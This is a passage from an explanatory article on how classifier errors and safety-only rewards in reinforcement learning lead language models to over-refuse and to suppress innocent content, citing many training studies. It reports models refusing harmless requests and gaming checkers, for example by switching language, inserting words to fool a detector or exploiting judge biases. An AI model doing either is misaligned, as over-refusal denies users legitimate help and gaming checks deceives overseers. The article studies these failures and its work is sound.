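Rad and colleagues derive the same factor for GRPO, which also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. In their analysis, training moves towards good answers if the true-positive rate is above the false-positive rate, towards bad answers if it is below, and towards neither if the two are equal. Their runs with a small Qwen model on Python programming problems followed this pattern.

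The optimum formula does not include prevalence. In the one-million-answer example, 99% of the flags were false, but if they fell at random they would not, on average, push the model away from any innocent subject. Low precision alone is therefore not enough to cause collateral suppression. Under the formula, every flagged text becomes rarer, but a model almost never writes the same long answer twice. A flag on one answer affects other answers through the features they share, and randomly flagged answers have no features in common that set them apart from the rest.

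The cancellation holds only on average, and when harm is rare, it takes a longer run for chance differences to become small relative to the correct flags. The 76,800-answer run in the earlier example had about seven correct flags and 768 false ones. If half of all innocent answers contain a numbered list, about 384 of the false flags would fall on answers with one, give or take 14. A chance surplus of 14 is twice the number of correct flags, so this run might push the model towards or away from lists harder than it pushes the model away from poisoning instructions. The number of correct flags grows in proportion to the length of the run, while the chance surplus grows only with the square root of the length, so in a run four times as long both would be about 28.

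In experiments, models tolerate a lot of random error, within limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers, such as programs that compare a model's final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. In this field a "positive" is a rewarded answer, so a wrongly rejected correct answer is called a false negative, though it is equivalent to a safety classifier's false positive. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the checker's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts were reversed on 30% of the questions.

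Random errors can also lower the final result when training stops early or includes a KL term. In Rad and colleagues' programming runs, the model scored 20.8 with an accurate checker. When the difference between the two rates was reduced to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 if most were wrongful acceptances. With a KL term, the model settles on a mix of good and bad answers that depends on this difference, so longer training may not close the gap in scores.

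### Errors that a model can avoid

A systematic error depends on a feature of the text. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, with 64 new problems per step, four answers to each problem and up to 500 steps. An answer earned 1 if its final number was correct and 0 if not, unless the built-in error changed the verdict. They then tested the models on 500 new problems:

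| Checker used in training | Qwen, share correct | OLMo, share correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21% | 16% |
| Accurate | 86% | 94% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85% | 89% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85% | 93% |
| Rejects correct answers that do not use that format | 85% | 85% |

The format in the last two rows is a code that starts a displayed formula, and it was the most common format among models trained with the accurate checker. When the checker rejected answers with this code, the models first unlearned the format and then improved almost as much as they would have with an accurate checker. For OLMo, this reduced performance far less than rejecting half of the correct answers at random, because the model could not avoid random rejections by changing its style. However, OLMo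 lost about nine points when the checker required the format, even though it could have avoided those rejections by using it.

In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Almost all correct answers failed at first, but the rejection rate soon fell. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

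In safety training, switching to Chinese corresponds to dropping an innocent feature that raises the classifier's score, and fooling the detector corresponds to keeping the content and adding text that lowers the score. The second solution may preserve innocent content, but it would preserve prohibited content just as well.

Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a checker rejects every answer in some subject area, the model has nothing to learn from there. With a safety reward, the model can still learn something, because it can avoid being flagged by refusing.

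The same experiments included checkers with a blind spot, meaning a feature that makes them accept wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", both models wrote imitation program code with made-up results, and at most 2% of their answers were correct. When it accepted any answer containing "Certainly", 64% of one model's answers and 54% of the other's were correct.

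In later runs with three-word phrases, two properties of the phrase explained most of the difference. These were how often the model initially used it and what Egashira and colleagues call its conditional advantage, the average advantage that an accurate checker would give answers containing it. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, frequent ones led to collapse, while rare ones faded away because the correct part of the reward worked against them. For a safety classifier, this suggests that the most dangerous blind spots are features that the reference model already uses often.

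Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their survey and conclude that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur. An audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, format or notation, all of which a model can learn to change. When researchers planted eight biases in judges that scored answers, models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Using several judges may not help much, because nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were worth about two independent ones.

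The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. It is more useful for understanding how models respond to a checker's errors than for understanding which errors safety classifiers make.

### When the user wanted the flagged feature

Egashira and colleagues' models could switch to Chinese with little loss of reward because the reward depended only on the final number. The switch would have made an explanation useless to an English speaker who had asked for one. When the reward also counts helpfulness, training makes an innocent feature rarer if the feature adds more to the penalty than to the helpfulness score. The same comparison determined whether the model answered or refused.

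If the penalty weight is 2, beta is 0.1, and mentioning bleach raises the classifier's score by 0.1, the penalty for mentioning it is 0.2. When a user asks how to clean an oven and baking soda would work equally well, bleach adds nothing to helpfulness. The penalty then divides the odds of mentioning bleach by about seven, and the user hardly notices.

If the user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, leaving out bleach might lower helpfulness by 0.6, which is more than the penalty, so training makes the model more likely to mention bleach. But if mentioning bleach raises the classifier's score by 0.4, the penalty is 0.8. The odds that the model mentions it then fall, again by a factor of seven, and the model withholds a safety warning that the user asked for.

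Some features can be left out of any one answer without loss, but not out of all of them. Suppose 5% of the reference model's short stories have a gay character, and mentioning that the character is gay raises the classifier score by 0.05. No user asked for such a character, so a story without one is just as helpful, and the reward for helpfulness does nothing to offset the penalty. After training, the share falls to 1.9%.

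### Dialects and mentions of minorities

Studies of early language models found losses of this kind. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods for reducing toxic language to GPT-2. None of them used a reinforcement learning reward:

- One fine-tuned the model on comments that people had labelled non-toxic.
- One used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it wrote.
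- One combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data.
- One generated ten texts and returned the one that a classifier rated least toxic.

Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The second method raised it 2.1-fold on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At full strength, the third method raised this ratio to almost 400.

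They trace these losses to the toxicity data. People who label comments are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words for minorities appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on these examples can learn to treat those words as evidence of toxicity, as OpenAI's early moderation classifier did when it rated the phrase "black women." as hateful.

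Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, confirmed the pattern with a larger, 1.4-billion-parameter model. They removed training documents with high toxicity scores, filtered the model's outputs, and used the classifier-steering method from Xu and colleagues' study. Again, none of these methods used a reward. Removing documents made the model worse at predicting text about all the groups they studied, but its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English.

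They also observed that precision falls as harm becomes rarer. They asked people to judge outputs that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, had scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these outputs were not toxic. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Penalising that model for high scores would have trained it largely on false positives, many of them tied to that word.

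The usual quality checks would not have revealed the damage. Human ratings of the outputs' comprehensibility, grammar and consistency changed by at most 1%, 4% and 1%, respectively. Average prediction loss, the logarithm of perplexity, can also change little when content is severely suppressed. If a model becomes 100 times less likely to write some 100-token text, its loss on that text rises by only log(100) ÷ 100, or 0.046 per token. For comparison, the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model differed by 0.25 from that of a model about a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap in loss between groups as evidence of bias, but warn against taking a small gap as evidence of fairness.

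Both studies show how a classifier's or dataset's bias can reach a model's output, but neither used a reward, so they don't show how much of that bias reinforcement learning would pass on. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 with a reward from a toxicity classifier and a KL term. They also trained the classifier to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation, so that it would be less likely to confuse a mention of a group with an attack on it.

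The model wrote 20 continuations for each toxic prompt in the test. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4%. The perplexity of the continuations hardly rose for most groups. It fell from 83 to 78 for prompts about African Americans but rose from 71 to 95 for prompts about religion.

These results fit the idea that a better classifier protects innocent text, but they do not establish it. Faal and colleagues did not train a second model with the uncorrected classifier, so we cannot tell whether the correction is why most groups fared well. Low perplexity can also mean that the model writes blander text. The researchers also did not count how often the trained model mentions each group unprompted, which is necessary to test for collateral suppression.

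### Current models as classifiers

Language models now do much of the work that toxicity classifiers did in 2021, and they make systematic errors of their own. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had seven models label news comments that crowd raters had already judged. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but didn't flag it when "they" replaced "you".

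Experiments that changed only the pronouns confirmed that the word "you" was part of the cause. In clearly harmless replies deep in a discussion, replacing "you" with third-person words lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 33.6% to 21.9%. Replacing "they" with "you" in other harmless replies raised Haiku's rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. The other models made the same mistake. When Yue and Vance set each model to flag as many comments as the crowd did, non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none.

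At that flag rate, the two Claude models agreed best with the crowd, but they also most distorted the trend in toxicity as a discussion gets deeper, because deeper replies address someone more often. Yue and Vance prove that errors unrelated to a comment's place in the discussion can only shrink such a trend. These errors multiply it by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, the same factor that weakens the training signal under random errors. Errors that follow the structure of the discussion can create a trend or reverse it.

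A developer who picked the most accurate of these models as a judge might pick one that is strongly biased against "you", and a chat model could learn from it to address people less directly. But Yue and Vance did not train a model on these labels, and Haiku did not over-flag "you" in dialogues between people and chatbots, so this mistake may not affect a chat model's reward. The study is about forms of address, so it does not show whether current models still over-flag dialects or mentions of minorities.

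### How refusal spreads to similar prompts

A false flag can also affect prompts whose answers the classifier scores correctly. Xue and colleagues' experiments showed refusal spreading from harmful requests to harmless ones with similar wording. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain such spreading by how training on one prompt changes the parameters that the model uses for another. In simplified form:

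change in refusal on prompt B ≈ learning rate × similarity of A and B × push towards refusal on A

Lu and colleagues measure the similarity of two prompts, A and B, by comparing how the model's scores for the first token of its reply to each prompt respond to small changes in each parameter. If the same parameter changes have similar effects on both prompts, an update that makes the model refuse A also makes it more likely to refuse B. They scale the measure so that a prompt's similarity to itself is 1. At a similarity of 0.5, training on A therefore raises the log-probability of refusing B by roughly half as much as training on B directly would.

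One study fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more toxic prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that sounded toxic, eventually more than 20% of them. The measured similarity between the two kinds of prompt was high throughout. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", a change small enough that a test counting refusals could easily miss it.

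To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues first trained the models to represent toxic and toxic-sounding prompts differently, which lowered the similarity, and then repeated the same fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 34%, while its share of safe replies to toxic prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. Adding toxic-sounding prompts to the fine-tuning data without the first step raised the share of harmless prompts answered to only 53%. This supports the idea that similarity causes the spread, although the extra step also made the model's answers somewhat worse on a general quality test.

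Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer supplies the refusals. With a classifier reward, the update on prompt A would come from the advantage of a refusal the model sampled. If the classifier flags every real answer to a harmless question about rat poison, a refusal gets a large positive advantage. The update then also makes refusal more likely on questions about weedkiller or drug doses, even if the classifier never flags an answer to them.

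This may not lead to frequent refusals, because the model can learn to answer those other questions again if they come up in training and the reward counts helpfulness. The model gets no such correction on questions that are missing from the training prompts.

### Rewards with nothing but a penalty

Innocent content can also disappear when the reward is only a penalty. Faal and colleagues' reward measured nothing but toxicity, so only the KL term kept the text readable. When they removed that term, the model produced nontoxic but useless text, writing a few words and then repeating a fragment such as "cour" over and over.

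An image generator lost quality in a similar way. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, from producing nudity. Several of their rewards used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. In the purely negative version, they trained only on unsafe prompts and multiplied the CLIP score by −1, so pictures that matched the prompt less received a higher reward.

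Their own method, the steering reward, shifts the CLIP representation of an unsafe prompt towards safe descriptions and rewards pictures that match the result. They also trained it on ordinary prompts. The table compares these two rewards with a third that encourages matches to ordinary prompts and discourages matches to unsafe ones. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a reference set, so lower is better. The unsafe score comes from a nudity detector.

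| Reward | Ordinary prompts | Unsafe prompts | FID | Mean unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | – | – | 90.9 | 0.99 |
| Match ordinary prompts, avoid unsafe ones | 7,000 | 1,900 | 99.6 | 0.246 |
| Avoid unsafe prompts only | 0 | 1,500 | 167.5 | 0.018 |
| Steering reward | 7,000 | 1,900 | 98.5 | 0.002 |

The purely negative reward removed nearly all the nudity but badly damaged the pictures. A random smear doesn't match an unsafe prompt, so the reward did nothing to keep the pictures recognisable. The steering reward removed even more nudity and reduced picture quality much less.

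Base rate neglect did not cause this damage, since every prompt in the negative run was unsafe. The comparison does not show whether the reward formula or the choice of prompts did, because the negative run was the only one without ordinary prompts. In the other runs, either the reward formula or the ordinary prompts could have kept the model drawing well.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder one-sided reward, which kept the ordinary prompts but described unsafe content to avoid and no safe content to aim for. On a standard set of risky prompts, it reduced detections of nude body parts from the original model's 646 to 15, compared with 31 for the full method. It was less effective against other harms. Across seven categories, including violence and self-harm, 33.4% of the resulting pictures were inappropriate, compared with 18.1% for the full method and 48.9% for the original model.

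## What have training runs reported about over-refusal?

Models trained with a reward for safety alone have refused almost every prompt on a safety test. Refusals stayed low or fell in most runs that also rewarded helpfulness. The developers picked many of the training prompts for being dangerous, so these runs are poor evidence about rare harm, though they are good evidence about one-sided rewards.

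### Safety as the only reward

The clearest comparison comes from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. The Qwen team used its verdicts to train Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that can answer directly or reason in writing first. They tried two rewards:

- The guard-only reward was 1 if the classifier labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A controversial label counted as a failure.
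- The hybrid reward was a helpfulness score from another model, but a refusal could score no higher than −5 and an unsafe answer no higher than −10.

All the training prompts were harmful requests, some of them disguised to get past a model's defences. The team first had the model answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 6,700 prompts for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with reasoning. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Two other models judged the answers' safety, in case the trained model had only learned to produce answers that Qwen3Guard wrongly rated safe.

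| Mode | Reward | Refusals | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Before training | 12.9% | 47.5% | 64.7% |
| Direct | Guard-only | 96.6% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Direct | Hybrid | 5.3% | 86.5% | 98.1% |
| With reasoning | Before training | 6.5% | 43.8% | 59.0% |
| With reasoning | Guard-only | 95.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| With reasoning | Hybrid | 6.2% | 83.4% | 97.4% |

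Both rewards used the same prompts, classifier and training algorithm, so the choice of reward explains the difference in refusals.

Most of these refusals were correct, since most of the test prompts were harmful. The team published one refusal rate for each model and did not separate harmful prompts from benign ones. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, 96.6% is about 2,135 refusals. Even if the model refused all 2,000 harmful prompts, it must also have refused about 135 of the 210 benign ones, so its over-refusal rate was at least 64%. With reasoning, the same calculation gives at least 49%. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it does not measure over-refusal.

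The guard-only model probably did not refuse most ordinary requests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, its win rate without reasoning fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. Refusing 64% of those requests would have lowered it far more. Its score on competition maths problems rose slightly, from 19.1% to 19.5%. A developer who checked only general benchmarks could have missed the over-refusal.

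The hybrid model's low refusal rate also needs careful interpretation, because the reward penalised refusals of harmful requests as well. If the 5.3% covers the whole test, the model refused no more than 6% of the harmful prompts. WildGuard classified nearly all of its replies as safe, while Qwen3-235B classified about one in seven as unsafe. Compared with the guard-only reward, the hybrid reward lowered safety by 2 or 13 percentage points, depending on the judge.

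*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* reports a similar collapse in early runs with a much smaller model. When the training prompts were all harmful and the reward measured only safety, the reward soon stopped rising and the answers became very short. The model then also refused harmless and ambiguous requests. The paper points out that refusing is only one way to exploit such a reward. A model asked how to make a Molotov cocktail could also reply that cocktails are sweet, or leave the answer blank.

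### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward that penalises both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. A language model estimates the probability that each of several short statements, such as "contains disallowed content", "refuses" or "is judgmental", is true of an answer. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model.

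The weights depend on how the model should respond to the prompt. If it should refuse, disallowed content lowers the reward most, and if it should comply, a refusal lowers the reward. Of 5,871 safety-related training prompts, 2,679 called for a normal answer, 2,679 for a flat refusal and 513 for a gentler refusal, for instance when a user was thinking about suicide.

The researchers compared this model with one trained only on helpfulness data and another trained on that data plus people's ratings of answers to the same safety prompts. In the table, "safe" means free of disallowed content, and the last three columns show how often each model refused harmless requests in different tests.

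| Training | Safe, human evaluation | Refused, human evaluation | Refused, internal test | Refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 4.5% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.5% |

The main result was an F1 score of 97.1 for the model trained with the rule-based reward, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety ratings. This F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of safe answers and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, so a percentage point of either counts about equally. The model trained only for helpfulness also beat the human-ratings model, with a score of 95.8. Yet on unsafe prompts from real conversations, only 69% of the helpfulness-only model's answers were safe according to the internal grader, compared with 99.8% for the human-ratings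 model and 96% for the rule-based one. A developer who cares more about preventing harm than about avoiding refusals could reasonably prefer the human-ratings model.

An earlier version of the human-ratings model refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the mix of examples in the rating data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model then gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety ratings made up only 1% of its data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a badly rated refusal to every harmless example.

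This failure resembles base rate neglect more closely than the Qwen result does. The reward model learned how good refusals usually are from a pool where most of them were correct, and the developers then used it on requests where refusing was wrong. But the mismatch was in how often refusals were correct, rather than in how common prohibited answers were.

The same study has some of the best evidence that a classifier's mistakes cause over-refusal. The researchers trained the same chat model with graders of four sizes. The smallest judged the statements correctly 44% of the time, and the largest 94%. They also checked how often the full reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one:

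| Grader | Mistakes on prompts to answer | Mistakes on prompts to refuse flatly |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Poor graders made most of their mistakes on harmless requests. Models trained with larger graders made fewer unnecessary refusals and were about as safe. The prompts were the same across these runs, so the difference came from the quality of the grader. Besides raising false alarms about harm, a grader could fail to notice a refusal or misjudge whether an answer was helpful.

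Heavier weights led to more refusals of harmless requests and fewer unsafe answers, as the optimum formula would suggest. With one set of hand-picked weights, a medium-sized model refused 9.7% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers 3.8% of the time. Multiplying the weights by ten raised refusals to 12.3% and lowered unsafe answers to 1.4%. With weights fitted to example answers, the model refused 6.3% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers 5.5% of the time.

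Removing the helpfulness score on safety prompts made little difference. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.3% to 8.7%, which could be due to chance. The rules still penalised these refusals, so the reward was not one-sided.

### Rewarding safe help

Yuan and colleagues tested the reward behind GPT-5, helpfulness × safety, on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version learned to either comply or refuse, and the other learned to give as much help as the safety policy allows, which they call safe completion. Both versions had the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same training recipe.

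The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A language model judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A flat refusal got 1, general safety advice got 2, and a complete answer got 4.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intentions are unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. Its helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts, but only slightly on benign and dual-use ones. Most of the gain in helpfulness therefore came from giving safe advice to people whose requests the model was right to refuse, which is a real benefit but does not reduce over-refusal.

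People compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30% of the time, and they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other's. In another test, of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless but suspicious-looking, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point at the same level of safety.

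These average helpfulness scores cannot be converted into refusal rates. A half-point rise could mean that complete answers replaced flat refusals in a sixth of all cases, or that general safety advice replaced them in half of all cases. The two versions also imitated different examples before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not account for the whole rise.

### Mixing harmful and harmless prompts

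Another way to discourage refusals is to reward safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* does this with TARS, a method for models that reason before answering. On harmful prompts, an answer gets the full reward of 1 if its highest score from OpenAI's moderation service is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. On harmless prompts, a general model of answer quality sets the reward.

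One study trained five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 prompts each, with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Versions trained on a larger share of harmful prompts resisted attacks better but also refused more of the safe prompts in XSTest. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

Kim and Kumar (2026) developed a successor called SEAR in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They suspected that many models first decide whether to refuse, then use their reasoning only to justify the decision. SEAR therefore rewards the model for considering harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for the answer is one minus the highest moderation score. On harmless prompts, it is the average of a quality score and a second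 model's judgement of whether the answer is a refusal. Half of the training prompts were harmful.

The SEAR evaluation used two automated attacks to test safety and three sets of harmless but suspicious prompts to test over-refusal. SEAR's combined score was 0.930, compared with 0.892 for the same starting model trained with TARS. A larger TARS model (7 billion parameters) scored 0.909. SEAR and the first TARS model used the same prompts and reward models, so the reward for reasoning probably explains most of the gap between them.

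The combined score understates over-refusal because it is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates. A model that blocked every attack and refused every harmless prompt would still score 0.71. SEAR's score would mean that it refused 7% of the harmless prompts if its safety and compliance rates were equal, or 15% if its safety were perfect. For the retrained TARS model, the figures are 11% and 23%.

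Training can reward helpfulness and still make a model harder to attack. Lee and colleagues rewarded their models for not refusing the 60% of prompts that were harmless, and one version added a helpfulness score on those prompts. In that version, the success rate of attacks on the Llama model fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% by the end of training.

### What over-refusal tests measure

XSTest contains safe prompts that people wrote to resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about killing a Python process. OR-Bench is much larger and uses language models to write harmful prompts, rewrite them as harmless ones that still sound toxic, and keep those that a model seemed likely to refuse.

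Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, built a harder set with a stricter filter. They kept a prompt only if at least one language model in a test group refused it. They then ran a fixed set of models on their own prompts and on four older collections:

| Collection | Harmless prompts | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 6.2% |
| XSTest | 250 | 12.1% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 14.0% |
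| OKTest | 350 | 19.8% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 40.5% |

The average refusal rate varied more than sixfold between rows, even though the models were the same in every row. Mu and colleagues' human-ratings model also refused 4.5% of the prompts on XSTest but 15.6% on their internal test. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same prompts.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusal is defined. On the FalseReject test set, DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the requests, which suggests that it refused about one in eight. When Zhang and colleagues counted partial help as a separate category, 99.7% of its answers gave at least some help, so by that count it flatly refused only about one in 300.

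The training runs in TARS, SEAR and the paper by Lee and colleagues also included prompts from OR-Bench, which are similar to those in the tests. Lee and colleagues removed any prompts that also appeared in their tests, but the rest still taught the model to answer harmless questions that sound toxic. A model can therefore improve on these tests without improving as much on harmless requests that look suspicious in other ways.

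### Refusals in ordinary use

A refusal rate on tricky prompts is not the rate that ordinary users see, because most ordinary requests look nothing like those prompts. Treating the two as the same is itself a form of base rate neglect. The overall rate depends on how common tricky requests are:

overall refusal rate = share of tricky requests × refusal rate on them + share of other requests × refusal rate on those

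In 2023, Meta measured how often Llama 2 wrongly refused borderline prompts and ordinary helpfulness prompts. It trained the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused 27% of 210 borderline prompts, up from 15% without any. The rate on ordinary prompts also rose, but only to 0.05%. If the model also refused 27% of the borderline requests among the ordinary prompts, such requests made up at most about one in 540 of those prompts.

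Llama 2's over-refusal was rare overall but severe for some users. Someone who wanted a recipe would almost never be wrongly refused, but a nurse asking about overdoses might be refused often. The low average rate understates the problem for people whose work regularly involves such subjects.

False positives can inflate measured refusal rates this low, just as they can inflate the measured rates of rare harms. If the classifier that counts refusals mislabels 0.1% of normal answers as refusals, a true rate of 0.05% will look like 0.15%.

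In developers' reports from 2026, over-refusal also varied by subject. Anthropic described "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, and reported one of the lowest rates of any recent model for Opus 5. But in Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests to its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also over-refused more. These results come from finished models that went through many kinds of training, so they cannot show the effect of any particular reward.

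Filters that run alongside a model can also block harmless requests that the model would have answered. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 could answer it instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic reported fewer false positives for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but still expected its filters to block some harmless uses. A chat model does not learn from a filter's mistakes unless the developer includes the filter's verdicts in the reward.

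### Rare harm or a one-sided reward?

A penalty for rare harm and a reward for safety alone can both lead to over-refusal, and the published runs are much better at revealing the second cause. Harmful requests were very common in their training prompts:

| Run | Harmful share of training prompts | Prompts on which the harm score counted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, both rewards | 100% | All |
| Rule-based rewards | 54% of safety-related prompts | All safety-related prompts |
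| SEAR | 50% | Harmful prompts only |
| Lee and colleagues | 40% | Harmful prompts only |
| TARS, main runs | 10% to 90% | Harmful prompts only |

In the last three rows, the developers gave the reward function labels showing which prompts were harmful, so answers to harmless questions were exempt from the harm score. In the one-in-ten-thousand example, the developer has no such labels, so the penalty applies to answers to everyone's questions about ovens and murder mysteries.

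The share of prompts that are harmful also differs from the share of answers that are prohibited, which falls as training succeeds. This makes even the Qwen result harder to interpret. As the guard-only model learned to avoid unsafe answers, the classifier's precision probably fell. A larger share of the penalties would then have applied to safe answers that discussed the subject, and the model could avoid those penalties by refusing.

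False positives may therefore have contributed to the guard-only model's refusals. A one-sided reward could also have caused the refusals even if the classifier made no mistakes, because an attempt to help with a harmful request is sometimes unsafe, while a refusal never is. The published results do not separate these two explanations. The same classifier could make the same mistakes under the hybrid reward, but refusing was no longer a good way to avoid them. The collapse in these runs therefore required a one-sided reward, whether or not false positives made it worse.

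To isolate the effect of rarity, a researcher would have to vary how common prohibited answers are, keep the classifier and the reward formula fixed, and apply the harm score to every answer. None of the runs described here did this, and a limited search found no other published run that did.

TARS comes closest to testing the effect of base rates, because it varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. Refusals fell as harmful prompts became rarer. However, each harmful prompt removed was replaced by a harmless one with a reward for helpfulness and no penalty for false alarms. The runs therefore show the effect of replacing safety training with helpfulness training, and they don't contradict the worry about base rates.

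Mu and colleagues also varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, while keeping the grader fixed. The grader did check answers to harmless prompts for disallowed content, so false alarms could lower the reward for those answers. The researchers found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But this experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity either, because the reward still treated the two kinds of prompt differently and penalised refusals of harmless ones.

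## Could penalising many innocent answers be worth it to prevent a rare harm?

A penalty that falls mostly on innocent answers can still be worth having if each prohibited answer does enough damage. Let K be the number of innocent answers that a developer would give up to prevent one prohibited answer. Suppressing flagged answers then pays when:

precision > 1 ÷ (1 + K)

In the one-million-answer example, the classifier flags 95 prohibited answers and 9,999 innocent ones, a precision of 0.94%, so suppressing all the flagged answers is worthwhile only if K is at least about 105. If K is 1,000, suppressing them prevents harm equal to the loss of 95,000 innocent answers and loses 9,999. If K is 50, the harm prevented equals the loss of only 4,750.

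Elkan derived this kind of threshold from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is, and pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Doctors use the same formula in reverse, to infer from people's decisions how bad they consider each mistake. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20% considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

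The classifier is also no use if K is too high. Five of the 989,906 unflagged answers are prohibited, so if K is above about 198,000, all the unflagged answers are worth suppressing too, and the model should not answer anyone.

Some flags may not be worth acting on even if the average precision is acceptable. Suppose 5,000 of the flagged answers are murder mysteries and only one of those mysteries is prohibited. Suppressing the mysteries is worthwhile only if K is at least 4,999, while a K of 53 is enough for the other flagged answers. A developer with a K of 1,000 should therefore penalise only the others.

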